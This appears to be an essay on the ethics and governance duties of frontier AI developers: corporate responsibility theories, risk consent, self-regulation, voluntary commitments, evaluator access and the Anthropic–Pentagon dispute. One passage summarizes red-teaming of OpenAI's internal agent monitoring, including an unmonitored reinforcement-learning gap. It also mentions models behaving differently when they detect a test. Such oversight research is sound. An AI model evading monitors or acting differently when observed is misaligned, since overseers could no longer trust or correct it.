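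2. Profit from a market failure, such as pollution that nobody pays for or a defect that buyers can't see, doesn't bring that benefit.
3. Regulation is supposed to correct market failures, but legislators lack information and the law is a blunt instrument, so it misses some.
4. A company therefore may not profit from a market failure merely because the law has not yet corrected it.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath turns this into practical rules. Companies should minimise negative externalities, reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, and avoid putting up barriers to new competitors. A developer that saved $50 million by skipping tests meant to protect strangers would break the rule on externalities.

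Endörfer and Larue (2024) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath asks either too much or too little. His ideal is Pareto efficiency, a state in which no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The efficient amount of pollution is seldom zero, since people downstream may prefer a little pollution and cheaper goods. But to find the right amount, a factory would need to know what each of them would accept, and only a perfect market would reveal that. Heath sometimes lowers the standard and asks only for exchanges that benefit both sides. A monopolist who overcharges would meet this lower standard, because his customers still prefer buying to going without. Two companies whose deal injured a third party would also meet it.

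They also describe a harm with no market failure. Ann grows red apples, and when fashion shifts to Bob's blue apples, she loses her only income and starves. Heath's rules do not protect her because the market has worked perfectly, and they would not protect the translator who lost her job to a language model either.

Endörfer and Larue's remedy would let companies make mutually beneficial deals, provided that they don't discriminate and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This version suits AI better than Heath's because a developer can often tell that it has done far too little testing, even though it can't calculate the ideal amount.

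### Imposing risk without consent

Endörfer and Larue condemn externalities because they leave third parties worse off "without compensation and without their consent". The same reason supports a duty that does not depend on markets, which is not to expose people to serious danger without their consent unless one could justify the danger to them. A frontier model can endanger people who have never used it and cannot avoid it. Developers must therefore reduce the danger until they could justify what remains to those people, whether or not a regulator requires it.

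Everyone imposes risks on others, and if doing so always required consent, nobody could drive a car, since any driver might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. Pedestrians can reasonably accept this risk because most of them also travel by car or depend on goods that come by road, and because drivers take standard precautions and carry insurance. Endörfer and Larue give the similar example of workers who tolerate a non-threatening level of air pollution because the local steel mill offers them good jobs. AI's benefits may eventually reach nearly everyone, so a developer could make the same case for some risks. It could not do so for a risk that a few weeks of testing would remove, because the people in danger gain almost nothing from an earlier release.

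The size of the risk to each individual also matters. In the earlier example, the company's preferred safety spending left a 0.67% chance of an accident, and another $2.6 billion would have cut it to 0.05%. Suppose the accident would kill 100,000 people, chosen at random from the world's eight billion. The extra spending would save about 620 lives on average, at roughly $4.2 million each. But it would reduce each person's risk of dying in the accident from one in 12 million to one in 160 million.

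Endörfer and Larue follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that we must justify our conduct to individuals rather than to groups. No individual can object much to a risk of one in 12 million, so on this view the company might owe nobody the extra spending, although 620 lives are at stake. If the accident would kill everyone, each person's risk would be about one in 150, and anyone could object. The consent argument is therefore strongest for dangers to humanity as a whole. For smaller or more thinly spread dangers, a defender of the duty must also appeal to the total number of lives at stake.

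Developers can't easily reply that nobody takes the larger danger seriously. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international regulation of AI, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the prominent people who have expressed worry about existential risk from AI.

### Knowing more than the regulator

A person who learns of a serious danger that others can't see ought to prevent it or warn them if doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. A developer sees its model's test results before anyone else, and it can run experiments that a regulator lacks the access and computing power to run. It should therefore act on what it finds, or tell someone who can, without waiting for a rule to require it.

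The duty has to cover what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, or a company could avoid the duty by not looking. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, mention an engineer who fails to check a meter that any reasonable engineer would have. The engineer's ignorance doesn't excuse the harm that follows. Ignorance didn't excuse DuPont's executives either, when they put off studying the chemical in their neighbours' water until someone sued.

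Friedman would object that technical knowledge does not qualify a company to make public policy. He was right that executives are not experts on inflation. But he also assumed that an executive is an expert in running his own company, and that expertise covers what the company's model did in testing. His objection does help to limit the duty. A developer knows better than any regulator whether its model can break into a bank's computers, but it has no special knowledge of how much unemployment a country should accept for faster growth.

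California already requires developers to report some safety information to the government, and the law may require more as regulators hire experts. But telling the government does not fulfil a developer's duty if officials can't act on the report in time. If a developer sends the state an alarming result on Thursday and releases the model on Friday, the public is in the same danger as if the developer had reported nothing.

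### The United Nations standard

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which governments have endorsed, make every company responsible for respecting human rights, whatever its size, ownership or structure. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations", even where a government neglects its own obligations. It covers at least the basic rights of workers and the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which include life, health and privacy. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, in *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, adds that where national law falls below international human rights standards, a company should follow the higher standard. If the two conflict, it should honour the international standards as far as the law allows.

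The Principles create no new obligations in international law, but they describe in some detail what a responsible company does. It looks for possible harm early in a project and again before each major decision, such as a product launch. It consults the people it might affect or, where it can't, independent experts. If it finds that it may cause harm, it takes the steps needed to prevent it. If it can't deal with everything at once, it starts with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. Good works elsewhere do not make up for failing to meet this responsibility, so a developer could not offset a reckless release by giving free software to schools.

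The United Nations lets a company include human rights in its ordinary risk management only if the company also considers risks to the people it might harm. A securities filing such as Anthropic's prospectus, which treats catastrophes as possible costs to the company, would not meet this standard on its own. Anthropic would need a separate assessment of the danger to everyone else.

The Principles partly answer Friedman's complaint about unelected executives, because a company that follows them applies a standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed, not one its managers made up. They give less guidance on a 1% chance of a disaster. They rank harms by scale, scope and whether anyone can put them right, but set no probability below which a company may go ahead.

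### Objections to every version of the duty

Friedman's charge that executives would be making public policy also applies to an executive who releases a dangerous model, since she decides how much risk the public will bear and nobody elected her to do that. If she holds the model back, she at least leaves other people as they were. The charge is fair when a company goes beyond preventing harm from its own products, for example by training its model to promote the political causes its founders favour.

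Even if a company has promised its investors returns, that promise does not give it a right to endanger other people. A driver who has promised to get his passengers to the airport by noon still has to slow down for children in the road. Stockholders cannot authorise the company to endanger strangers, because they have no right to do that themselves. They do have a right to honesty, so a company that expects to give up profit for safety should tell investors before they buy. Public benefit corporations do this in their charters. Their stockholders resemble the owners in Friedman's exception, who set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit.

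Companies more often argue that restraint is useless because a competitor would do the same thing anyway. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, who told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that if his bank had stopped lending before the financial crisis, competitors would have met its customers "with glee" within a week.

The argument depends on how much of the harm competitors would cause anyway. Take the earlier example of a delay that costs $300 million and, if no rival steps in, spares outsiders an expected $2 billion of harm. If a rival's model would cause 60% of that harm, the delay still prevents $800 million of it. The delay would cost more than it saved only if rivals caused over 85% of the harm. A leading developer's rivals usually have weaker models, so for a while they would probably cause less than that. If rivals were more careless,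 they could cause more harm than the delay avoided, and a careful company would then have a reason to stay ahead of them, although every company is inclined to think it is the careful one.

Releasing a dangerous model may still be wrong even if a competitor would otherwise cause the same harm. A hired killer who accepts a contract is a murderer, even if he knows that someone else would have taken it. And if five developers each released a dangerous model because the other four would, excusing each of them for that reason would leave none of them responsible for a harm they had caused together.

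People seem to use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" selectively. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) describes an experiment in which subjects did not act on this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to choose selfishly if another person could do so in their place.

 Few norms yet exist about releasing AI models, so developers may find the excuse unusually tempting.

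A company can also admit that a release is wrong but ask others not to blame it, because competition left it no choice. Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, goes further and proposes five conditions under which common practice makes conduct right. Heath thinks competition can at most excuse an act that is still wrong, and only for companies that have lobbied for rules against it.

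The last objection is that the duty has no clear limit, since a company could always run one more test. But a duty not to harm people is narrower than a duty to help them, so it doesn't require a developer to cure malaria. In the worked example, the duty would stop requiring more spending at $3.0 billion, where another dollar spent on safety prevents only a dollar of harm. Real developers can't locate that point exactly, but doctors and drivers can practise medicine and drive without knowing the exact limit of the reasonable care that negligence law requires of them.

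### Who bears the duty

Friedman wrote that only people can have responsibilities, but many philosophers think a large company with settled ways of making decisions can be responsible in its own right. Silver and Garofalo show that this dispute affects who can use competition as an excuse. They start from Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", a condition in which no common authority protects people from one another. Hobbes thought people in this condition need not follow moral rules that would put their vital interests at risk. Companies are in a similar position, because governments allow and even encourage them to drive one another into bankruptcy.

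If a company fails, a director may lose her fees and an engineer his job, but the law still protects their lives and liberty. If only people have duties, as Friedman believed, nobody at the company can excuse a wrong by saying the company was fighting for survival. If the company is responsible but has no moral worth of its own, as Christian List and Philip Pettit think, its survival isn't important enough to excuse a wrong. The excuse works only if a company's survival matters morally in itself, which few philosophers accept. Even then, it would excuse only the company, not the staff who carried out its policy.

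Within an AI developer, people with more power and knowledge should bear more responsibility. Directors control the budget and can stop a release, so they bear most of it. Under the UN Principles, a company's most senior level should approve its human rights policy, and the company should align staff incentives with that policy. The chief executive has to make sure that warnings reach the board without being softened. A researcher can't order a delay, so she isn't to blame for a release she opposed, though she is to blame for playing down a bad result. Even Friedman accepted that conscience may lead a person to refuse to work for particular companies or to leave a job.

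Investors may bear some of the duty too. In a review of Heath's 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*, Mejia and Mass explain that Heath has extended his rules from managers to everyone who takes part in a capitalist economy. Under the extended rules, a fund that pressed a developer to skip its tests would share the blame.

### Lobbying against rules

Companies often cite their compliance with the law as a defence, which is much less convincing if they helped to weaken that law. Companies' involvement in weakening the law would also trouble Friedman, because he expects an elected government to set the rules and companies to seek profit within them. Heath says companies should not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections. The United Nations says they should not undermine a state's ability to protect human rights, and that their lobbying should be consistent with their published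 commitments.

Developers may sometimes oppose safety bills without breaching their duty, because some bills are bad and legislators need to hear from the people who know the technology best. A company's conduct can help show whether its opposition is honest or self-interested. An honest opponent tells legislators what it knows about the danger, gives them the same reasons in private as in public, and suggests another way to prevent the harm. For example, California's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in response to opposition. A developer that feared auditors would leak its secrets could have proposed stricter confidentiality rules. A developer that opposed the audits because they might have exposed poor testing would have breached its duty.

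Asking for more regulation can be wrong too. A large developer that backed an expensive licence because smaller rivals couldn't afford it would be using public power for private gain. Heath counts such favour-seeking among the market failures that companies may not exploit. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* replies that favour-seeking is a failure of government, and amends his approach accordingly.

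Heath also thinks that companies in industries that regularly exploit market failures should lobby for better rules. Silver and Garofalo agree, and add that this is unlikely to cost enough to put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when they endorsed their employees' call for tools to pace AI development. Favaro and Clark's statement that Anthropic would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same also fits Heath's condition, provided the company works for such an agreement. But an endorsement takes little effort, and a company's lobbying on specific bills is better evidence of whether it supports better rules.

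### Three cases

Suppose a developer has a model that meets every legal requirement, but its testers think it may give real help to someone making a biological weapon. They want a 90-day delay, which would again cost $300 million and spare outsiders an expected $2 billion of harm. All four arguments support protecting the outsiders, and the harm is almost seven times the cost, so the company owes them a precaution, though not necessarily the delay. If it could remove most of the danger by blocking questions about pathogens, or by selling the model only to customers it had checked, it could release the model on time.

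The answer depends on the estimate of expected harm, which in practice would come from a few worried people with incomplete results. If the expected harm were only $100 million, the company would owe outsiders the cheap precautions but probably not the delay. A board has reason to doubt a low estimate when its members' bonuses depend on the release.

In the next case, a developer's usage records show that doctors who rely on its model to read scans become worse at spotting tumours when the model is unavailable. No statute specifically covers this harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argued in 2025 that regulators dealt piecemeal with risks such as privacy and consumer safety and ignored the existential threat. California's SB 53 has since addressed catastrophes, but it covers only large single incidents, so a slow loss of skill across thousands of hospitals would not qualify, regardless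 of how many patients died as a result.

The duty from superior knowledge is strongest here because only the developer has the records. The developer should tell hospitals what it has found, pay for a proper study and perhaps change the product so that doctors record their own reading before they see the model's. Heath would reach the same result through his rule on gaps in information. Friedman's ban on deception would stop the company from advertising that its model improves doctors' skills, though it might let the company say nothing. The consent argument is less decisive because hospitals chose to buy the model and many patients benefit from it, but neither hospitals nor patients can consent to a danger the developer has not disclosed.

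The hardest case is a safeguard that would bankrupt the company. Suppose it costs $5 billion a year, more than the company has, and prevents an expected $50 billion of harm. The company can then stay in business only by exposing other people to expected harm worth ten times what it saves. It should withdraw the model, even if that means closing. Under the UN Principles, a company should prevent the harm it may cause, with no exception for one that can't afford to. If the safeguard prevented only $1 billion of harm, the company would have a good reason to look for a cheaper one.

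Silver and Garofalo might excuse a company that chose to survive, but only if it could not have avoided a serious competitive disadvantage in a less harmful way. A developer would rarely meet that condition, because it could sell an older model, restrict the new one to safer uses, merge with a richer company or ask the government to impose the safeguard on its rivals as well. Even if excused, the company would still owe its victims compensation.

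Heath describes a case where the excuse is more persuasive. Around 2009, a loophole in American regulation rewarded paper mills for burning more fossil fuel, and mills did so to avoid bankruptcy. Each mill added a little to a large problem, and the government could end the practice by closing the loophole. But a developer that released the weights of a model able to design a pandemic virus could cause enormous harm by itself, and no later change in the law would undo the release.

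## What holds companies to promises the law does not enforce

A moral duty binds a developer whether or not anyone enforces it. A social obligation is an expectation backed by people who can punish the developer without going to court. Customers can leave, engineers can resign and neighbours can picket. A company that alone knows of a danger in its model has a moral duty to act but no social obligation, because nobody can punish it over a danger they haven't heard of. A company can also face heavy social pressure to do something it has no moral duty to do, or even something wrong.

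Many of AI developers' safety promises began as social obligations. The companies made them in public, to governments and to their own staff, but signed nothing that a member of the public could sue to enforce.

### Shame and conscience

Elhauge, in *Corporate Managers' Operational Discretion to Sacrifice Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, asks whether the managers of a timber company may refuse to clear-cut its land when clear-cutting is legal and profitable but most people think it irresponsible. The usual defence is that restraint pays in the long run, but Elhauge supposes the managers admit that it doesn't, and thinks they may still refuse. The business judgment rule gives them that freedom in practice. Elhauge argues that society is better off for it, because even the best legal penalties are imperfect and need to be supplemented by social sanctions, such as a neighbour's contempt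 or a boycott, and by moral sanctions, which come from the manager's own conscience. A strict duty to maximise profit would require managers to ignore both. In Delaware, though, the managers' admission would be riskier than Elhauge suggests, given the ruling against Craigslist's founders.

These sanctions reach managers more easily than stockholders. A manager who orders trees cut down may have to defend the decision to her children, while someone who owns the company through a pension fund may not know about it. But the freedom that lets managers act on conscience also protects those who have eccentric moral views or feel no scruples. In *Comment on Elhauge*, Donohue asks whether giving managers more of this freedom would raise social welfare at all.

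Managers' freedom to give up profit later can also help a company profit at the start, because it makes their promises believable. Teaching materials from Aspen Publishing give the example of workers who develop skills that are useful to only one employer, on the understanding that it won't cut their pay once they are stuck there. No court enforces that understanding, so it works only if shame or conscience would stop managers from breaking it. An AI developer can recruit researchers in the same way, by promising to be careful with what they build. The promise wouldn't attract researchers if they believed the board would drop it as soon as it became expensive.

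### The social licence of a pulp mill

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, examined why pulp and paper manufacturers often did more for the environment than the law required. They use "social licence" to mean the demands a company must meet to be tolerated by the people around it, whether or not those demands are law. They studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Over three decades, tighter regulation and political pressure had brought large improvements at all of them, and most had gone beyond compliance in several ways. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences between mills, but pressure from local communities and environmental activists helped to explain them.

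Most of the pressure on the mills therefore came from law, and the social licence added to it. The social licence itself relied partly on the state, since neighbours have more influence over a mill when they can complain to an inspector. Gunningham and colleagues write that the social licence affects a mill's reputation, how strictly officials enforce existing rules, and how tight the next permit will be.

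Frontier AI developers face less of this pressure from the people they might harm. People who live beside a mill can smell it, know who owns it and will still be there next year, while the people an AI model might harm are scattered across the world and mostly don't know they are at risk. A developer's customers are easier to identify, but what they want varies by company. Gadinis (2026) contrasts Anthropic, whose biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers, with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and so gains from a chatbot that keeps people talking. SpaceX, which owns xAI, presented an "Unhinged" voice mode as a benefit to users in its prospectus. A bank's disapproval would hurt Anthropic more than xAI.

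### Responsible Care

The chemical industry once tried to regulate itself by social pressure alone. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most people made no distinction between careful companies and careless ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

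The codes required companies to reduce their waste but set no amount. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. Its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but for years it expelled no one, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI developer's safety framework is similar in that the developer chooses both the thresholds and the tests.

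King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, from 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

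Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used the programme to hide poor performance. Membership made good and bad companies look alike, and after an accident a member could say it had followed accepted practice.

The second finding is less secure than the first. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between companies and so estimates the effect of membership only from those that joined or left during the period. In that model the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but so few companies had joined or left that the model could have missed a real difference. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The data give good reason to doubt that Responsible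 Care made its members improve faster, but weaker reason to think that it made them worse.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Its progress sped up after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox think the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members. The reporting law may also have contributed, because it let anyone see what a factory released, whether or not its owner was a member.

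King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one detailed study credits with making American reactors much safer. The institute inspected plants itself and twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. Responsible Care later moved in this direction, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing lists compulsory compliance and audits among its features. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes also draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

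### What companies did after promising the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-made images and sound, report on their models' limits, study risks to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

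*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two of them scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67% and Apple, which came last, 13%. The average was 53%.

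Average scores differed widely between promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Labelling had the highest average, 92%, but many companies earned those points automatically because they made no models that produce images or sound.

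These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies may have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. In other places the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the best scores, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

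At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had done so by the deadline, while xAI had published only a draft. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework, but to find out whether it follows the framework, they need access to the test results and to the people who interpreted them.

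### When a promise becomes enforceable

Some voluntary promises become enforceable because a company has made them publicly. The most direct example is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks on catastrophic risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how a company benefits from writing the framework it must follow, since it can use ambiguous wording as a defence.

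Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about important matters. According to Gadinis, Anthropic's prospectus opens with a letter from its founders saying the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". If that were false, investors who lost money as a result could sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission has already punished false claims about AI, though on a small scale. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Vague statements are safer for a company, because courts usually hold that no reasonable investor relies on a phrase like "committed to responsible development". Securities law compensates only investors, so a member of the public harmed by the model would get nothing from such a suit.

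Consumer law covers promises to customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers with deceptive statements. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 the company settled by accepting a formal order, in effect a second promise under the commission's supervision. The large penalty came only in 2019, when Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order.

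All three routes give companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can more easily show that a developer broke the promise "we will test every model for at least 90 days" than "we will test every model adequately." Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be precise and open to public checking, but more precise promises carry greater legal risk. California limits how much companies can leave out by fixing the subjects that a framework must cover, but not how specific it must be. Some reduction in what companies promise may be worth accepting, because a modest promise that a company will keep is more useful to people making plans than an ambitious one it won't. The loss is greater where ambitious promises, even half-kept ones, were raising standards across the industry.

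### Employees

Employees are the insiders best placed to notice a broken promise, and they are hard to replace. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers for a right to warn the public about dangers without losing their jobs or their shares. Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Signing such a letter carries little risk when many colleagues sign and the employer approves, but an employee who acts alone to report her own company's failure takes a much bigger risk.

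OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

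Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets such as unreleased weights, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But colleagues who can't see the evidence will notice only that three people who dealt with an outside evaluator no longer work there. SB 53's ban on retaliation may not help in a similar case, because it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and METR is a private organisation. Staff who are unsure what they may share with outside evaluators will probably share much less than they are allowed to.

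### Evaluators with inside access

Independent evaluators could be the informed outsiders that the chemical industry lacked. Gadinis argues that Anthropic writes rules for itself and explains its decisions well but is still weak at monitoring whether it has failed. He cites five decades of scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the problems long before anyone else. At a frontier AI developer, even insiders may not know. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it doesn't monitor every deployment.

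In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can demand narrow redactions in what they publish but can't block a report. A month later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. They may publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

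In an earlier test of such access, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have escaped notice. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Outsiders could not have found that gap by reading OpenAI's published framework. The company has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

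The evaluators still lack the nuclear industry's other advantage, a regulator that can shut down a plant. They can embarrass a developer, but the developer can decline to renew their access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, as an auditor does with a large client. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will at least be required by law, but they will only check whether a company follows its own plan.

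### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Social pressure does not always favour caution. In 2026 Anthropic's most powerful customer punished it for keeping restrictions that no law required.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (now the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The agreement barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts Amodei's explanation that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what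 AI could do.

On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also threatened to do the opposite, declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied that the company could not agree "in good conscience". On February 27 President Trump banned federal use of Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic answered that no punishment would change its position on the two uses.

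Hegseth complained that unelected technology executives wanted a veto over military operations, which is close to Friedman's objection to executives who make public policy. But Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The objection would be strong if Anthropic had tried to direct the armed forces, but a company that declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic had also trained and tested the model, which gave it the kind of knowledge that supports a duty to act.

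The refusal put far more at risk than the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a larger loss helped its case in the lawsuit. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts. Investors do not seem to have panicked, given the company's valuation by June.

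Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". With a willing competitor available, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic with little loss to itself. But the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, and others from retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges.

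Anthropic's usefulness to the government gave it some protection, and a developer with an ordinary product would have had less to bargain with. In April, while the lawsuits continued, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. Her ruling protects a developer that speaks about safety, but she stressed that the department may still choose any AI supplier it likes.

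In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the majority's concern that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The majority's concern therefore applies more to how a developer trains its model than to the terms Anthropic refused to drop.

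Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, any developer negotiating limits on military use will risk losing much more than the contract.

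## Company structures meant to protect a mission from shareholders

A company's promise to be careful lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it, and stockholders can usually replace those people. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed who chooses their directors and what the directors may consider. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX keep the ordinary duty to stockholders, and their founders can outvote everyone else.

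| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses three of seven and shares the choice of a fourth; the founders' company in practice chooses the rest | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | Stockholders, with the founders casting most of the votes |
| What directors may weigh | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit | The same, but only the mission on safety matters | Stockholders' long-run interests |
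| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he names | Executives |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Who can sue over the mission | Stockholders with at least $2 million of stock | Stockholders with a large enough stake; the attorneys general of Delaware and California | Nobody, as the charter sets no public mission |

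### The duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it does not set how much weight each should get. Anthropic's charter names its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter requires it.

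The people affected have no right to enforce any of this. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the company's conduct, so a hospital that loses its data to an AI-assisted attack gains no legal claim from the developer's being a PBC. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue, since 2% of the company would cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives for the listing.

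A stockholder who gets to court still faces a strong defence. Delaware judges first applied it to the sale of a public benefit corporation in July 2026.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

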